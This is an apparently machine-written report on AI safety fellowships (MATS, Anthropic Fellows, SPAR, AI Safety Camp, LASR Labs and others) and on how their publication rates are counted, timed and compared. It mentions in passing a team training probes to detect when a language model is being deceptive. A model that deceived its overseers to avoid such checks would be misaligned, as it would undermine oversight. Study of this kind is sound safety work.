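# Research produced in AI safety fellowships and how good it is

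## What AI safety fellowships are and what they produce

AI safety researchers study how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour their developers did not intend. Some examine the inner workings of models, some test models for dangerous behaviour or design ways to supervise them, and others work on law and policy. A common way into the field is a fellowship, a programme of a few months in which a newcomer (the fellow) carries out a research project under an experienced researcher (the mentor).

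Fellowships both train people and produce research, but organisers differ in how much weight they give each. AI Safety Camp, which runs online, calls itself primarily a training programme in which people learn by doing. LASR Labs, in London, describes itself as "built for research output". A project that ends without a paper may therefore count as a failure in one programme and an ordinary result in another.

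### The main programmes

Seven programmes account for much of the research in this report. MATS, originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, is a nonprofit that matches fellows with mentors from AI companies and independent research groups, mostly in Berkeley and London. The Anthropic Fellows Program similarly matches fellows with mentors from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. SPAR (Supervised Program for Alignment Research) pairs part-time participants with mentors remotely. AI Safety Camp forms teams around projects that their leaders have proposed in advance. LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research) also works in teams, and ERA brings fellows to Cambridge, England. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) began as a three-month summer fellowship for researchers from other disciplines.

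| Programme | Length and format | Latest cohort | Stated research aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10 weeks in the current cohort, 12 in some others; full time; optional extension of 6 to 12 months | 28 September to 4 December 2026 | An independent research project, with a plan midway and a presentation at the end |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months | Over 200 fellows since early 2025; next cohort in January 2027 | Public outputs, such as a paper |
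| SPAR | 3 months, remote, 5 to 20 hours a week | Spring 2026, over 130 projects | Concrete work that helps participants win later positions |
| AI Safety Camp | 3 months, online | January to April 2026, at least 27 projects | Whatever the project leader proposes |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks, full time, London | Next cohort 11 January to 9 April 2027, in teams of 3 or 4 | One academic-style paper per team |
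| ERA | 10 weeks, in person, Cambridge | Next cohort 18 January to 26 March 2027, in three tracks | Research on reducing catastrophic risk from AI |

Fellowships of similar length put very different amounts of labour and equipment into their papers, which matters when comparing those papers. MATS expects 40 hours a week, so each fellow works about 400 hours in a ten-week cohort. SPAR fellows work roughly 65 to 260 hours over three months. A LASR team spends one week choosing a project and twelve weeks on the paper. At 40 hours a week per person, those twelve weeks come to between 1,400 and 1,900 hours of work on one result. MATS gives each autumn fellow $8,000 a month for computing time, and Anthropic gives about $15,000, while SPAR is a volunteer programme.

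The organisers also measure size in different units. MATS counts fellows, with 98 fellows and 57 mentors in Summer 2025 and a planned 120 fellows and 100 mentors in Summer 2026. SPAR usually counts projects. It offered over 80 in its autumn 2025 round and expected more than 200 participants, or about two and a half per project. AI Safety Camp had 159 participants in 2024 and 32 projects in 2025, so these figures do not show whether it grew or shrank.

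The MATS and Anthropic fellowships have both grown. MATS added its first autumn cohort this year and now runs three cohorts a year. Anthropic's program began in March 2025 with a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 fellows, and Anthropic wanted each of them to finish with a research paper as first or joint first author. Fellows now have four months, and Anthropic asks for public outputs, which need not be papers. The pilot fellows' output is therefore a poor baseline for judging later fellows.

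Some projects don't aim to produce a paper. The 2026 AI Safety Camp included a YouTube channel with a goal of 1,000 subscribers and an effort to contact hundreds of people and organisations that campaign against the harms of AI. It also included conventional experiments, such as one on when "probes" (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity for signs of trouble) stop working on new data. A publication rate, meaning the share of fellows in a stated group with at least one publication by a stated date, would judge the YouTube team and the probe team by the same standard. MATS now has a milder version of this problem, because its autumn cohort includes a track for people who want to found organisations or build up the field.

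### Kinds of output

The quickest formal product is a preprint, a paper posted online without peer review, usually on a server called arXiv. Moderators at arXiv check that a submission fits its subject category and has the form of a scholarly work. They do not peer review it, so a preprint can appear within days of the last experiment, and being on arXiv is not evidence that its findings are correct.

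Peer-reviewed machine learning research appears mainly at conferences, above all NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Authors submit main-track papers by a fixed deadline, normally with their names removed. Several reviewers score each paper, the authors reply, and a more senior researcher recommends acceptance or rejection. This process takes months. Workshops are smaller events attached to a conference. Their review is usually lighter, and most let authors submit the same work to a main track later. Main-track and workshop papers are easy to confuse in a list of achievements because both carry the conference's name. LASR Labs distinguishes them, reporting three papers at the main NeurIPS 2025 conference and a best-paper award at an ICML 2025 workshop. Journal articles are the standard product in most other sciences, but their review has no fixed deadline and often involves several rounds of revision,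 so it is hard to fit into a programme of ten or thirteen weeks.

Much writing on AI safety skips both routes and appears on the Alignment Forum, a moderated site for research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Members post there directly, and their posts also appear on LessWrong, a more open site where newcomers can write. Moderators can promote a LessWrong post to the Forum. Readers vote on posts and argue with them in public, sometimes within hours, but there is no formal refereeing like a conference's. The format suits early results, failed experiments and arguments without experiments. One team at the 2026 camp set out to find the smallest set of assumptions that leads to human extinction by AI, and expected to produce only a LessWrong post or a series of them.

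Code and datasets can matter more than the paper that describes them. Anthropic's fellows released a tool for tracing the internal steps a language model takes to reach an answer. Other researchers can run it on the models it supports, changing features inside a model to see how the output changes. Fellows also build benchmarks, which are sets of tasks for measuring models. Gabriel Mukobi, for example, built one for cooperation between language models as a fellow at ERA in 2023. Other fellows write policy reports for governments or companies instead of other researchers. Examples from ERA include Claire Dennis's work on a role for the United Nations in governing AI models and a study by Tom Reed and Jack William Miller of how states could verify an international AI agreement.

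Some fellowship work is never published. According to *Mentor*, SPAR's 2025 recruitment listing, projects must submit a midterm and a final report, but these go to the organisers and are not publications. MATS fellows present at a closing symposium, and a poster there may be the only record of a project. Most programmes advertise only their best papers, but AI Safety Camp's summary of its 2025 edition also describes unfinished and inconclusive work. One team studied how models handle numerical time series, and after three months it had methods, preliminary results and a plan to continue. Another team examined the errors of sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into simpler features. Some of its experiments were inconclusive, and it got stuck training another tool it needed. The same team also wrote a paper on whether a small Google model plans its words ahead,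 which is the only part of this work that a list of publications would include.

The same result may also appear in several of these forms. A team might describe it first in a forum post, then in a preprint, then in a workshop paper, and a year later in a main-track paper with more experiments. Anyone compiling a list of outputs has to decide whether to count these as one output or four.

### Programme, extension and alumni work

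When an organiser credits a paper to a fellowship, fellows may have done the work during the programme or finished it in an extension, a funded period afterwards in which selected fellows continue their projects. The organiser may also count a paper because its author is an alumnus, even if they wrote it years later in a job or a doctorate, on a subject unrelated to the fellowship.

The extension is often the longest of the funded periods. At MATS it lasts 6 to 12 months, after a ten-week programme. MATS accepted roughly 80% of the fellows who applied for an extension in recent cohorts, but the share of a whole cohort that continues may be lower because this figure excludes fellows who didn't apply. Pivotal, a nine-week fellowship in London, offers up to six more months and accepted about 90% in its last cohort. Fellows who work with Anthropic's mentors at MATS frequently receive funding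 and mentorship after the programme, and MATS says this usually leads to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author. Much of the research credited to ten-week programmes therefore took far longer than ten weeks.

How much research a fellowship appears to produce depends on the period counted. In a hypothetical case, Lena joins a ten-week programme and works on one project with a second fellow. By the last week they have published a forum post with early results and released their code. During a six-month extension they write the full paper, post it as a preprint and present a short version at a workshop. Three months after the extension ends, a conference accepts the paper for its main track. Lena then takes a job at an AI company, where she co-authors three papers on other subjects over the next two years.

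| When the organiser counts | Lena's distinct papers | Every public item, versions counted separately |
|---|---|---|
| Last day of the programme | 0 | 2 |
| Last day of the extension | 1 | 4 |
| Two years into her job | 4 | 8 |

All of these numbers are correct. Using the first row, Lena's programme could truthfully say that she had published no paper. Using the last, it could claim four papers, or eight items, five of which the fellowship paid for. The main-track version is a borderline case. Lena did the work while the fellowship was paying her, but the paper was accepted later, so it falls inside the extension only if the organiser counts by when the fellows did the work rather than by date of acceptance.

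When two fellows write a paper together, both can say they published, so their programme reports two published fellows and one paper. Adding up each fellow's publications separately would count the paper twice. Fractional counting avoids this by dividing the credit for a paper equally among its authors, but it gives a fellow who did most of the work the same share as a colleague who read the draft.

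Organisers' totals seldom separate work done during a fellowship from work done in extensions or afterwards. MATS's current application page lists over 215 research publications in the last four years, with more than 17,000 citations and an organisational h-index of 59, which means that 59 of the publications have at least 59 citations each. MATS does not break these figures down by period. Its earlier call for the Summer 2026 cohort listed over 150 papers, 7,400 citations and an h-index of 37. Publications rose by about two-fifths between the two pages, while citations more than doubled. Citations can rise even in a year when no new fellow publishes anything, because old papers continue to be cited.

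Anthropic uses a narrower measure. It reports that over 65% of its fellows "have published work from their fellowship", which excludes unrelated work from later jobs. The figure does not show whether fellows finished within the four months or long after, or whether they published papers or blog posts. In its appeal for funds, AI Safety Camp listed seven papers that came out of the camp, along with $1.4 million in later grants to its projects, 43 jobs for alumni and ten new organisations. Only the papers are research output, since the grants and jobs are evidence about careers and funders' confidence. The camp gave no dates to show how many of the papers the teams had finished by the time it ended.

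## How a fellowship project becomes a paper

At MATS, a project takes shape before the fellow arrives, because staff recruit the mentors, who then pick fellows to suit their own research. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) describes this process for a cohort of 63 fellows whose main programme ran from 8 January to 15 March 2024. There were 429 applicants, and mentors accepted between 2.6% and 33% of those who applied to them. Most often the mentor and fellow then worked out a project together, with the mentor steering, though some mentors assigned a topic or offered a list.

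Some of those fellows had started even earlier. Neel Nanda, a mentor who studies the inner workings of models, took 30 people through about a month of online training, which ended with a two-week sprint of research in pairs. He chose ten of them for the main programme, mainly based on their work in the sprint. The successful pairs carried on with the same projects, so their ten-week projects had begun before Christmas.

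### Who chooses the question

Programmes differ in how much of the choice of project they leave to the fellow. Anthropic's mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor. SPAR's mentors post projects and participants apply to them, so a participant has largely settled on a question before joining. Either way, an experienced researcher has already thought about the question, which saves a newcomer weeks of searching. One MATS fellow said their research would have been far less valuable without their mentor's advice on which directions to pursue. But fellows and mentors can be badly matched. Another fellow realised too late that one of their mentors wanted only to write code and skip the larger questions.

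At AI Safety Camp, the person with the idea also leads the team, so a project can depend heavily on one volunteer. According to the camp's summaries of its 2023 projects, one team of about a dozen people was supposed to explore new ways of working with language models. Its leader fell ill at the start and often had other commitments afterwards. The members split the work into six smaller projects, which produced an app, a writing plugin and several posts.

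PIBBSS lets its fellows shape more of the research question, because they know fields that their mentors often do not. *Retrospective*, by the organisers Nora and Dusan, describes the 2023 round, in which 18 fellows worked with 11 mentors from June to September. One fellow turned a mentor's general interest in the overlap between neuroscience and interpretability into several project ideas, then chose one and carried it out. A handful had no mentor at all, which the organisers allowed only when they liked the proposal and had evidence that the fellow could work alone. The fellows also had to learn the basics of AI risk in reading groups during the programme. One of the 18 submitted no written work.

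### Plans and first experiments

MATS required each fellow in the 2023-24 cohort to write a research plan halfway through the programme. Fellows described a way AI could cause harm, argued how their research would reduce it, and set out a project with specific goals. Ten former fellows graded the plans. By the fifth week a fellow has usually chosen a question and tried something, so a plan written then mainly serves to check whether the project is worth the remaining time.

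Many fellows reused parts of their plans in applications to the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports AI safety work. This saved them effort, but it is awkward to write down doubts in a text that may become a grant application. PIBBSS asked for reports at the start, middle and end, and each included a "pre-mortem", in which the fellow imagines that the project has failed and explains why. Nora and Dusan believe that the reports increased the amount and quality of the research. But they introduced the reports in the same year as a six-week residency in Prague, and that year's fellows had on average about three more years of research experience than the previous group. Any of these changes could account for the improvement.

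Between the formal documents, the fellow makes most decisions alone. MATS mentors met their fellows at least once a week, and the median fellow estimated that their mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them. Over ten weeks, that is about 20 hours, compared with roughly 400 hours of the fellow's own work. A mistake in an early experiment, such as a flawed dataset or a missing comparison, can therefore go unnoticed for days. Remote fellows can get even less supervision. In the closing weeks, one had a single meeting of 20 to 30 minutes a week and spent most of it reporting progress.

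Fellows also have a reason to hide problems from the mentor who could help them, because that mentor also judges whether they should continue after the programme. MATS responded by giving fellows a research manager, a staff member who asks each week about progress, obstacles and computing needs and passes a summary to the mentor. One mentor said that without these summaries they would have caught small problems much later or not at all. The median fellow estimated that research management had increased what they accomplished by 10%, but MATS had no comparison group to check this against.

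### Changing course

Mentors and fellows usually decide between themselves whether to drop an idea, often without a formal review. AI Safety Camp's 2023 summaries show how far a project can drift from its proposal in about three months. One team set out to improve the quantilizer, an algorithm that picks at random from the better options instead of always taking the one that looks best. Designers of such algorithms worry that an AI system with slightly wrong goals would do great damage by pursuing them to the limit. The team spent most of its time on the underlying theory instead. It concluded that a system with well-calibrated beliefs about the true goal always does best by maximising expected value, although a system with badly chosen starting beliefs can go very wrong. The team published these conclusions as a forum post.

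A second camp team examined a language model that its leader had trained by rewarding it for winning debates against itself. The team ran tests and read philosophy, and found fundamental problems with the leader's original proposal. These findings were useful, but a conference reviewer may think they offer little to people who had never considered the proposal.

A failed attempt is easier to publish when the fellow can explain why it failed. At PIBBSS, Martín Soto looked for a decision-making algorithm that satisfied a list of desirable properties. The one he found had many of them but lacked some important ones, and he used this failure to work out which properties conflict.

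Fellows have limited time to change projects. A fellow who abandons a project in the fifth week of a ten-week program has five weeks to find another question, run the experiments and prepare a talk. Someone with a weak but working first idea may therefore reasonably decide to keep it.

### From the closing talk to a draft

The 2023-24 MATS cohort finished with a two-day symposium where each fellow gave a ten-minute talk to other fellows and local researchers. A fellow therefore needs a talk ready in the last week, and a few clear figures may be enough for that. A paper also has to place the result among earlier work, rule out other explanations and give enough detail for others to repeat the experiments.

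MATS expected fellows to do most of this writing in the extension, which ran from 1 April to 19 July that year. At the time of the retrospective, MATS had given extension places to 36 of the 63 fellows. The others had to write up their work around a job or a degree, and nearly half the cohort were students. At the end of the main programme, over 60% of fellows named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in the field.

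AI Safety Camp teams also had work left when the camp ended. A team reviewing what neuroscience has found about human values still had papers to read and expected to need a few more months for its report. Another had completed a formal write-up on whether language models give answers that match their own explanations, but had not yet posted the preprint. An experienced author with few experiments to run can write a long paper within a programme. One PIBBSS fellow wrote most of a paper of more than 70 pages in about six weeks at the Prague office.

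### Submission and review

The authors choose where to submit the paper, and a mentor who is a co-author normally has a strong say. Submitting too early has lasting consequences at ICLR, because it publishes every submission, including rejected and withdrawn ones, with the authors' names at the end of the process. In its call for papers for the 2027 conference, ICLR tells first-time authors to keep working if they are unsure that their paper is substantial enough or completely correct.

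From this year, ICLR allows each person at most one submission on which no author qualifies as a reviewer. At the 2026 conference, about 20% of submissions were of this kind. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. Many were low-quality or machine-generated, so these figures are a poor guide to how a careful fellow would fare. The limit usually won't apply to fellows whose mentor is a co-author, and matters more to those who work without a mentor or finish a paper after the mentor has moved on.

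Review then takes about three months. Submissions to ICML 2026 were due on 28 January. The organisers spent two weeks matching papers to reviewers, gave reviewers four weeks, and allowed eleven more days for emergency reviews. Authors had two weeks to respond and learned the result on 30 April. Reviewers often ask for further experiments, and a fellow whose programme has ended may have to run them without the programme's computing budget.

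The most common outcome of submitting a paper is rejection. ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions for that year's conference and accepted 5,355, or 27.4%. Authors withdrew another 5,042, many presumably after seeing poor reviews. ICLR accepted 39% of the 13,763 papers that received a decision.

### One cohort against the conference calendar

The autumn 2026 cohort at MATS runs from 28 September to 4 December, not counting any extension. That is too late for fellows to submit work from the programme to this round of ICLR or NeurIPS. ICLR's deadline for full papers was 25 September, three days before the fellows started. NeurIPS required its 2026 workshops to decide on papers by 29 September, the second day of the programme.

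The first main-track deadline fellows can meet is ICML's, which is 14 January 2027 for abstracts and 22 January for full papers. That gives them seven weeks after the programme ends, including the holidays, to turn a closing talk into a finished paper. ICML plans to announce decisions on 3 May. ICLR's workshops decide sooner, since ICLR suggests a submission deadline of 1 February and requires workshops to post accepted papers publicly by 26 February.

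*Future Meetings* listed no dates for NeurIPS 2027, and ICLR has not announced dates for 2028, so the last two rows of the table assume that both conferences repeat their 2026 timetables.

| Venue | Papers due | Decision | Time from the end of the programme to the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2027, main track | 25 September 2026 | 16 December 2026 | Closed before the programme began |
| ICLR 2027, workshops | 1 February 2027 (suggested) | By 26 February 2027 | 12 weeks |
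| ICML 2027, main track | 22 January 2027 | 3 May 2027 | 21 weeks |
| NeurIPS 2027, main track | Early May 2027 (projected) | Late September 2027 (projected) | About 42 weeks |
| ICLR 2028, main track | Late September 2027 (projected) | Mid-December 2027 (projected) | About 54 weeks |

Among these three conferences, an accepted workshop paper from this cohort could appear in February 2027 at the earliest, and a main-track paper in May 2027. The main-track paper would not be presented until ICML meets in Rio de Janeiro at the start of August. A preprint or forum post could go online this month.

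Fellows who miss ICML's January deadline by a week would wait until May to submit to NeurIPS and until late September for a decision, nearly five months later than ICML's. Rejected authors can resubmit to the next conference within days. On the 2026 pattern, the NeurIPS deadline would fall three days after ICML's decisions, and the ICLR deadline would fall one day after NeurIPS's decisions. Authors see their reviews weeks before the decision, so they can revise in the meantime. A paper that succeeds on its third attempt would still be accepted more than a year after the fellow's last day.

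The time of year a cohort ends also affects conference submissions. LASR Labs' next cohort should finish its papers by 9 April 2027, about four weeks before the projected NeurIPS deadline.

### What the delay does to a count

This MATS cohort will probably have no papers accepted to a main track when it ends, however good its research is, and the total would keep rising long after the fellows had finished. Suppose the cohort completes 40 papers by January, sends them all to ICML, and resubmits each rejected paper to the next of the three conferences. If every conference accepts 27.4% of submissions, the ICLR rate for 2026, the number of accepted papers after *k* rounds is 40 × (1 − 0.726^*k*). This gives 11 papers in May 2027, 19 by the end of September and 25 by the end of the year.

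The example assumes faster publication than is likely, because few cohorts would have every paper ready in January and some authors give up after a rejection. Its acceptance rate may be too low, since most fellows have an experienced co-author. Counting preprints removes the wait for reviewers, but an early count would still miss papers that fellows finish during an extension.

Publication delays also lower the publication rate of a growing programme. Suppose 20% of fellows have published when their cohort ends and 80% have done so two years later. A programme with 50 fellows who finished two years ago and 50 who have just finished would have a combined rate of 50%. If the new cohort had 150 fellows instead, the rate would be 35%, even though fellows would eventually publish equally often in both cases. This may affect Anthropic's figure of over 65%, but Anthropic does not say how many of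 its fellows had only recently finished.

An organiser can avoid the distortion by counting each cohort's papers the same length of time after the cohort ends, for instance 18 months. For the current MATS cohort that would be June 2028, by which time a paper could have gone through three rounds of review. At three cohorts a year, MATS will have run about four more by then, and will have chosen their mentors and fellows without knowing the current cohort's count.

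## How many fellows publish, programme by programme

A publication rate is the share of fellows in a group who have published by a given date. Programmes differ in what they accept as a publication, whom they include in the group and when they measure the rate. Each of these choices can change the rate by tens of percentage points.

### One group, several rates

AI Safety Camp paid the research firm Arb Research to assess its results. For its *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Arb Research looked up 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth editions. Of these, 67 (66%) had written something about AI, counting LessWrong posts, and 48 had a publication on AI or AI safety. Arb Research gives the second share as 48.5%, but 48 out of 101 is 47.5%. Only 21 people (21%) had published for the first time after the camp, not counting their camp projects and any work that grew out of them.

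All three rates describe the same 101 people. The first two also include anything they wrote before they joined, so none of the three shows how many people published their camp project.

The denominator matters most when a programme's publication rate comes from a survey. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from Winter 2021–22 to Summer 2023, about their careers. Of the 72 who answered, 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme. Those 72 were 46% of the alumni, which implies about 157 alumni in all and about 49 known to have published. The rate for all alumni would be 31% if nobody who skipped the survey had published, and 85% if all of them had. People with a paper to report are probably more willing to answer, so the true rate was probably below 68%.

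The date of the count can matter just as much. While recruiting for spring 2025, LASR Labs reported that all of its 2024 teams had submitted papers to workshops or conferences. In a later recruiting post, it reported that NeurIPS workshops had accepted all five papers. The teams had already written them when the first post appeared. Publication occasionally takes much longer. A project that began at the first AI Safety Camp in early 2018 reached NeurIPS in 2021.

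### Anthropic's two figures

The publication rate Anthropic reports for its fellows has fallen. In its call for applications due by 12 January 2026, Anthropic said that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers. It now says that over 65% of its more than 200 fellows since early 2025 have published work from their fellowship. Anthropic gave no headcount with the earlier percentage, so that figure could cover a few dozen people or a hundred.

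Newer cohorts could account for the whole difference. In January, Anthropic was recruiting for four-month cohorts that would start in May and July 2026. The July fellows are therefore still in the programme in early October, and the May fellows finished only weeks ago. Anthropic does not say whether its 200 fellows include these cohorts. If 40 of the 200 were still in the programme and had published nothing, the 130 published fellows would make up 81% of the 160 who had finished, almost exactly the old rate.

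A larger intake could also have lowered the rate, if mentors had less time for each fellow or accepted riskier projects. If everyone had finished and the 80% figure covered the first 60 fellows, the rate for the other 140 would have to be about 59% to bring the total down to 65%. If it covered the first 100, the rate for the rest would have to be 50%. Drops that large would be worrying if the later fellows had had as long to publish as the earlier ones, but they had less time.

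The definition changed as well. "Produced papers" could include a manuscript that nobody outside Anthropic has read. "Published work" excludes unpublished manuscripts but also covers tools such as Petri, which tests how models behave. Anthropic has not released the numbers needed to tell which change matters more.

The group may have changed too. In January, applicants had to choose between a safety programme and a separate security programme, and the 80% figure appeared in the safety programme's advertisement. Anthropic's current page lists security among the fellows' research areas. If the 200 now include security fellows, some may have worked on attacks that Anthropic would rather not describe in public.

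The shorter time to publish is the most likely of these explanations to have had a large effect, because the programme has grown quickly. Rates for each cohort would settle this, but Anthropic releases only the combined figure.

### MATS

MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, an unsigned 2026 page outside MATS's main website, gives the most detailed count for any fellowship. It apparently draws on the programme's own record of alumni publications. Most cohorts have two rows, apparently one for fellows who did only the main programme and one for those who continued into the extension. The table below combines the two rows.

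| MATS cohort | Fellows in the record | With at least one publication | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (Winter 2023–24) | 51 | 33 | 65% |
| 6 (Summer 2024) | 75 | 57 | 76% |
| 7 (Winter 2024–25) | 73 | 56 | 77% |
| 8 (Summer 2025) | 96 | 57 | 59% |
| 9 (Winter 2026) | 87 | 12 | 14% |

For cohorts 5 to 8 together, the rate is 203 out of 295, or 69%. With cohort 9 it falls to 215 out of 382, or 56%. (MATS's application page also gives the number 215, but for publications rather than people.)

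Most of the drop in the last two rows is due to recent fellows having had less time to publish. Cohort 9 had about six months, compared with about two years for cohort 6, and the page includes a warning against comparing their rates for this reason. Even so, 14% is low for six months if the record includes preprints. Either few fellows had finished a paper by then or staff had not yet entered the newest papers.

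Cohort 5 had the most time to publish but has a lower publication rate than cohorts 6 and 7. The page counts fellows who return for a later cohort only in the later one, so the early cohorts lose some of their most committed members, which may partly explain the gap. MATS had 63 fellows in Winter 2023–24, but the table includes 51. If the missing 12 had all published, the rate for that cohort would be 71%, and if none had, it would be 52%. Chance could also explain much of the gap, since each fellow in a group of 51 changes the rate by about two percentage points.

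The record behind the page has 584 entries for the 382 people in the table, probably because people who took an extension or came back have several entries. The table has 12 published fellows in cohort 9, but a second table on the page has 13. The count also covers any publication after the programme, so a paper from a later job appears to count as much as one that a fellow began with a MATS mentor.

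The page is mainly a test of whether MATS could have predicted from fellows' applications who would publish. For four groups of fellows, a statistical model scored between 0.72 and 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.75 means that, given a random published fellow and a random unpublished one, the model rates the published one higher three times out of four. These scores are probably too high, because MATS tested the model on the same fellows used to build it. For cohort 6, the plausible range was from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.88.

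In the two newest cohorts, the strongest single predictor of whether a fellow published was the reviewers' score for their existing publication record. This matters when comparing programmes, because a fellowship that admits people who already publish will report a higher rate than one that admits beginners, even if both teach equally well.

The publication rate depends heavily on what counts as a publication. *MATS 8.0 Research Projects* (Michala, Filan and Kidd, 2025) reports that all 98 fellows in the summer 2025 cohort contributed to the poster session at the closing symposium, so counting posters would give a rate of 100%. About a year later, the publication record shows a rate of 59% for almost the same group.

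MATS's own total of over 215 publications in four years is a better guide to how much research it produces, but it can't be converted into a publication rate because fellows often share papers. MATS's research page names the fellows among each paper's authors. It lists eight papers dated between 15 September and 7 October 2026, with 13 different fellows. The papers have 39 author places, two-thirds of which belong to mentors and other collaborators. If credit for each paper is split equally among its authors, the fellows' share is about 3.1 of the eight papers. This share doesn't measure how much of the work they did, and some of them may have run most of the experiments.

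### Programmes that count projects

LASR Labs, which reports publications by team, says that four of its five teams in 2023 had papers accepted by NeurIPS workshops or the ICLR conference, and that all five teams in 2024 had papers accepted by workshops. That is nine of ten teams over the two years, or about 30 people with a publication at the usual three or four people per team.

Every LASR team sets out to write one paper, so a high rate is unsurprising. The rate is also easier to interpret than most, because the papers come from the programme itself and each has passed some form of review.

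LASR Labs reports that NeurIPS accepted 50% of the papers from its spring 2025 cohort. The earlier figure of 100% was for workshops, so the two are not comparable. LASR Labs does not say how many papers the cohort wrote, but it had three papers at the main NeurIPS conference that year. If all three came from that cohort, the cohort wrote six.

SPAR has made the strongest claim with the least detail. While recruiting for spring 2026, it told applicants that "most projects lead to published papers or preprints with mentee co-authors" (mentees are its fellows). It supported this with a selection of papers, and mentioned acceptances at ICML and NeurIPS and coverage in *TIME* magazine. These examples show that some projects lead to papers, but not that most do.

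SPAR could test this claim publicly by listing the titles of the papers from a single round. SPAR (2025) announced more than 160 researchers and over 45 projects for its spring 2025 round, although the same announcement also gives the number of projects as over 40. If most projects lead to papers, the spring 2025 round would have produced at least 23 from 45 projects, and the 130 projects of spring 2026 would eventually produce at least 66.

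The claim is still plausible, because it covers preprints as well as reviewed papers, and SPAR's mentors bring projects they want help with and may finish themselves. Many pairs also keep working together after the three months. But the publication rate for projects can be much higher than the rate for the people in them. The spring 2025 round had about three and a half participants per project. If four people start a project, two leave when the programme ends, and the other two finish a preprint with the mentor, the project counts as a success even though only half of its participants have published.

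### Papers, posts and software

A rate based only on papers would leave out most of what AI Safety Camp produces. Teams add their own outputs to the camp's public list, which has 62 entries for the first eight editions: 45 posts, nine papers and eight pieces of software. The posts include a video and several series, and one of the papers was still a draft.

The ninth edition, which took place in 2024, shows how hard it is to count even from a list. It has 22 entries, six of them labelled as papers. One paper appears twice, and five entries are promises or drafts, such as a note that a team intends to publish its experiments. That leaves 16 distinct products:

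| Type of product, 2024 edition | Entries on the list | After removing the duplicate and unfinished posts |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 6 | 5, one of them a draft |
| Posts and series of posts | 13 | 8 |
| Software | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 22 | 16 |

Three of the 16 listed teams wrote all five papers, and two of those three wrote two each. Eight other teams had only posts or software, and the remaining five had nothing finished. AI Safety Camp had 159 participants that year, so the edition produced about one paper for every 32 participants.

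This is a low estimate. One entry, listed as a post, covers eight pieces by members of one team, including a survey paper. Some of the unfinished projects may also have led to papers that nobody added to the list. But the list would have to be missing many papers for the camp's output to resemble that of LASR Labs, where three or four people produce one paper.

When AI Safety Camp appealed for money to keep running, a commenter looked through the papers it had credited to its projects and found only two from 2022 or later. The organisers replied that they wanted people on the edge of the field to try research and find out whether it suited them, and did not focus on getting participants to submit to highly selective journals or conferences. That is a reasonable aim for a part-time programme run by two people, but it makes the number of papers a poor measure of the camp and an even worse way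 to compare it with MATS.

Fellows at programmes better known for papers also publish posts. In MATS's 2024 survey of its early alumni, LessWrong posts were the most common type of publication, at 45%, so the 68% who had "published" include people with no paper. The more recent MATS record counts only papers, so its 69% for later cohorts does not show that the publication rate has stayed the same.

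Lists of outputs can also mix finished and unfinished work. In its summary of the 2025 edition, AI Safety Camp (2025) describes one paper that a team had submitted to the AAAI conference and another that two participants co-authored with their project leader. A third team planned to publish three or more papers. Together these make at least five papers, but it might be that none had been accepted.

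### The rates side by side

PIBBSS and ERA do not report publication rates that can be compared with these. PIBBSS fellows submitted written work to the organisers in 2023, but it did not have to be public. ERA highlights individual projects and appears to give no overall rate.

| Programme and group | What counts | Result | Who counted, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, "previous cohorts" | Fellow produced a paper | Over 80%, no headcount | Anthropic, by January 2026 |
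| Anthropic, since early 2025 | Fellow published work from the fellowship | Over 65% of more than 200 | Anthropic, autumn 2026 |
| MATS, cohorts 1 to 4 | Alumnus published alignment research, including posts | 68% of 72 who answered | MATS, 2024 |
| MATS, cohorts 5 to 8 | Fellow has at least one recorded publication | 203 of 295 (69%) | MATS, unsigned page, 2026 |
| MATS, cohort 9 | Same | 12 of 87 (14%) | MATS, unsigned page, 2026 |
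| LASR Labs, 2023 and 2024 | Workshop or conference accepted the team's paper | 9 of 10 teams | LASR Labs, after the 2024 cohort |
| LASR Labs, spring 2025 | NeurIPS accepted the paper | 50%, number of papers not given | LASR Labs, early 2026 |
| SPAR | Project led to a paper or preprint | "Most", no count | SPAR, winter 2025–26 |
| AI Safety Camp, editions 4 to 6 | Participant has any publication on AI | 48 of 101 (48%) | Arb Research, undated |
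| PIBBSS, 2023 | Fellow submitted written work | 17 of 18 (94%) | The organisers, after the 2023 round |
| ERA | – | No rate | – |

The figures in the table come from people who work, or appear to work, for the programme concerned, except those from Arb Research, which the camp commissioned. SPAR gives neither a numerator nor a denominator. Anthropic's first figure and LASR Labs' latest are percentages without a total, so it is unclear how much one more paper would have changed them.

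The table cannot be used to rank the programmes. LASR Labs' 90% and the camp's 48% differ partly because LASR's figure counts teams that all set out to write a paper, while the camp's counts individuals who may have joined to make videos. Anthropic's figure excludes work from later jobs, while the MATS record appears to include it.

The most useful evidence on how likely a fellow is to publish comes from MATS's sixth and seventh cohorts. They had about 18 months to two years to publish, and 113 of their 148 fellows (76%) did so. That rate applies to people whom mentors had picked from a large pool of applicants, and many of them also had months of extra funding after the main programme.

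## What happens to projects after the programme ends

Few research projects are complete after ten weeks. In MATS's review of its spring 2024 extension, almost all fellows said they had continued because their research had only just gained momentum and was far from publishable. A project's outcome then depends on follow-through, which is any work on it after the programme ends, up to publishing or extending its result.

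### How projects end

Some teams finish early. One team at the 2025 AI Safety Camp trained probes to detect when a language model is being deceptive. According to AI Safety Camp, the team started in early January and submitted its work to a workshop in mid-February. It spent the next two months on further experiments, such as comparing kinds of probe and checking how much its results depended on how it had filtered its data.

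Other projects continue because the mentor wants the result. Abram Demski led a theory project at the same camp. He lectured on his research agenda and met each of the four participants almost every week. All four helped him revise a paper explaining his approach, and two became co-authors. The paper was Demski's own, so finishing it didn't depend on what the participants did next.

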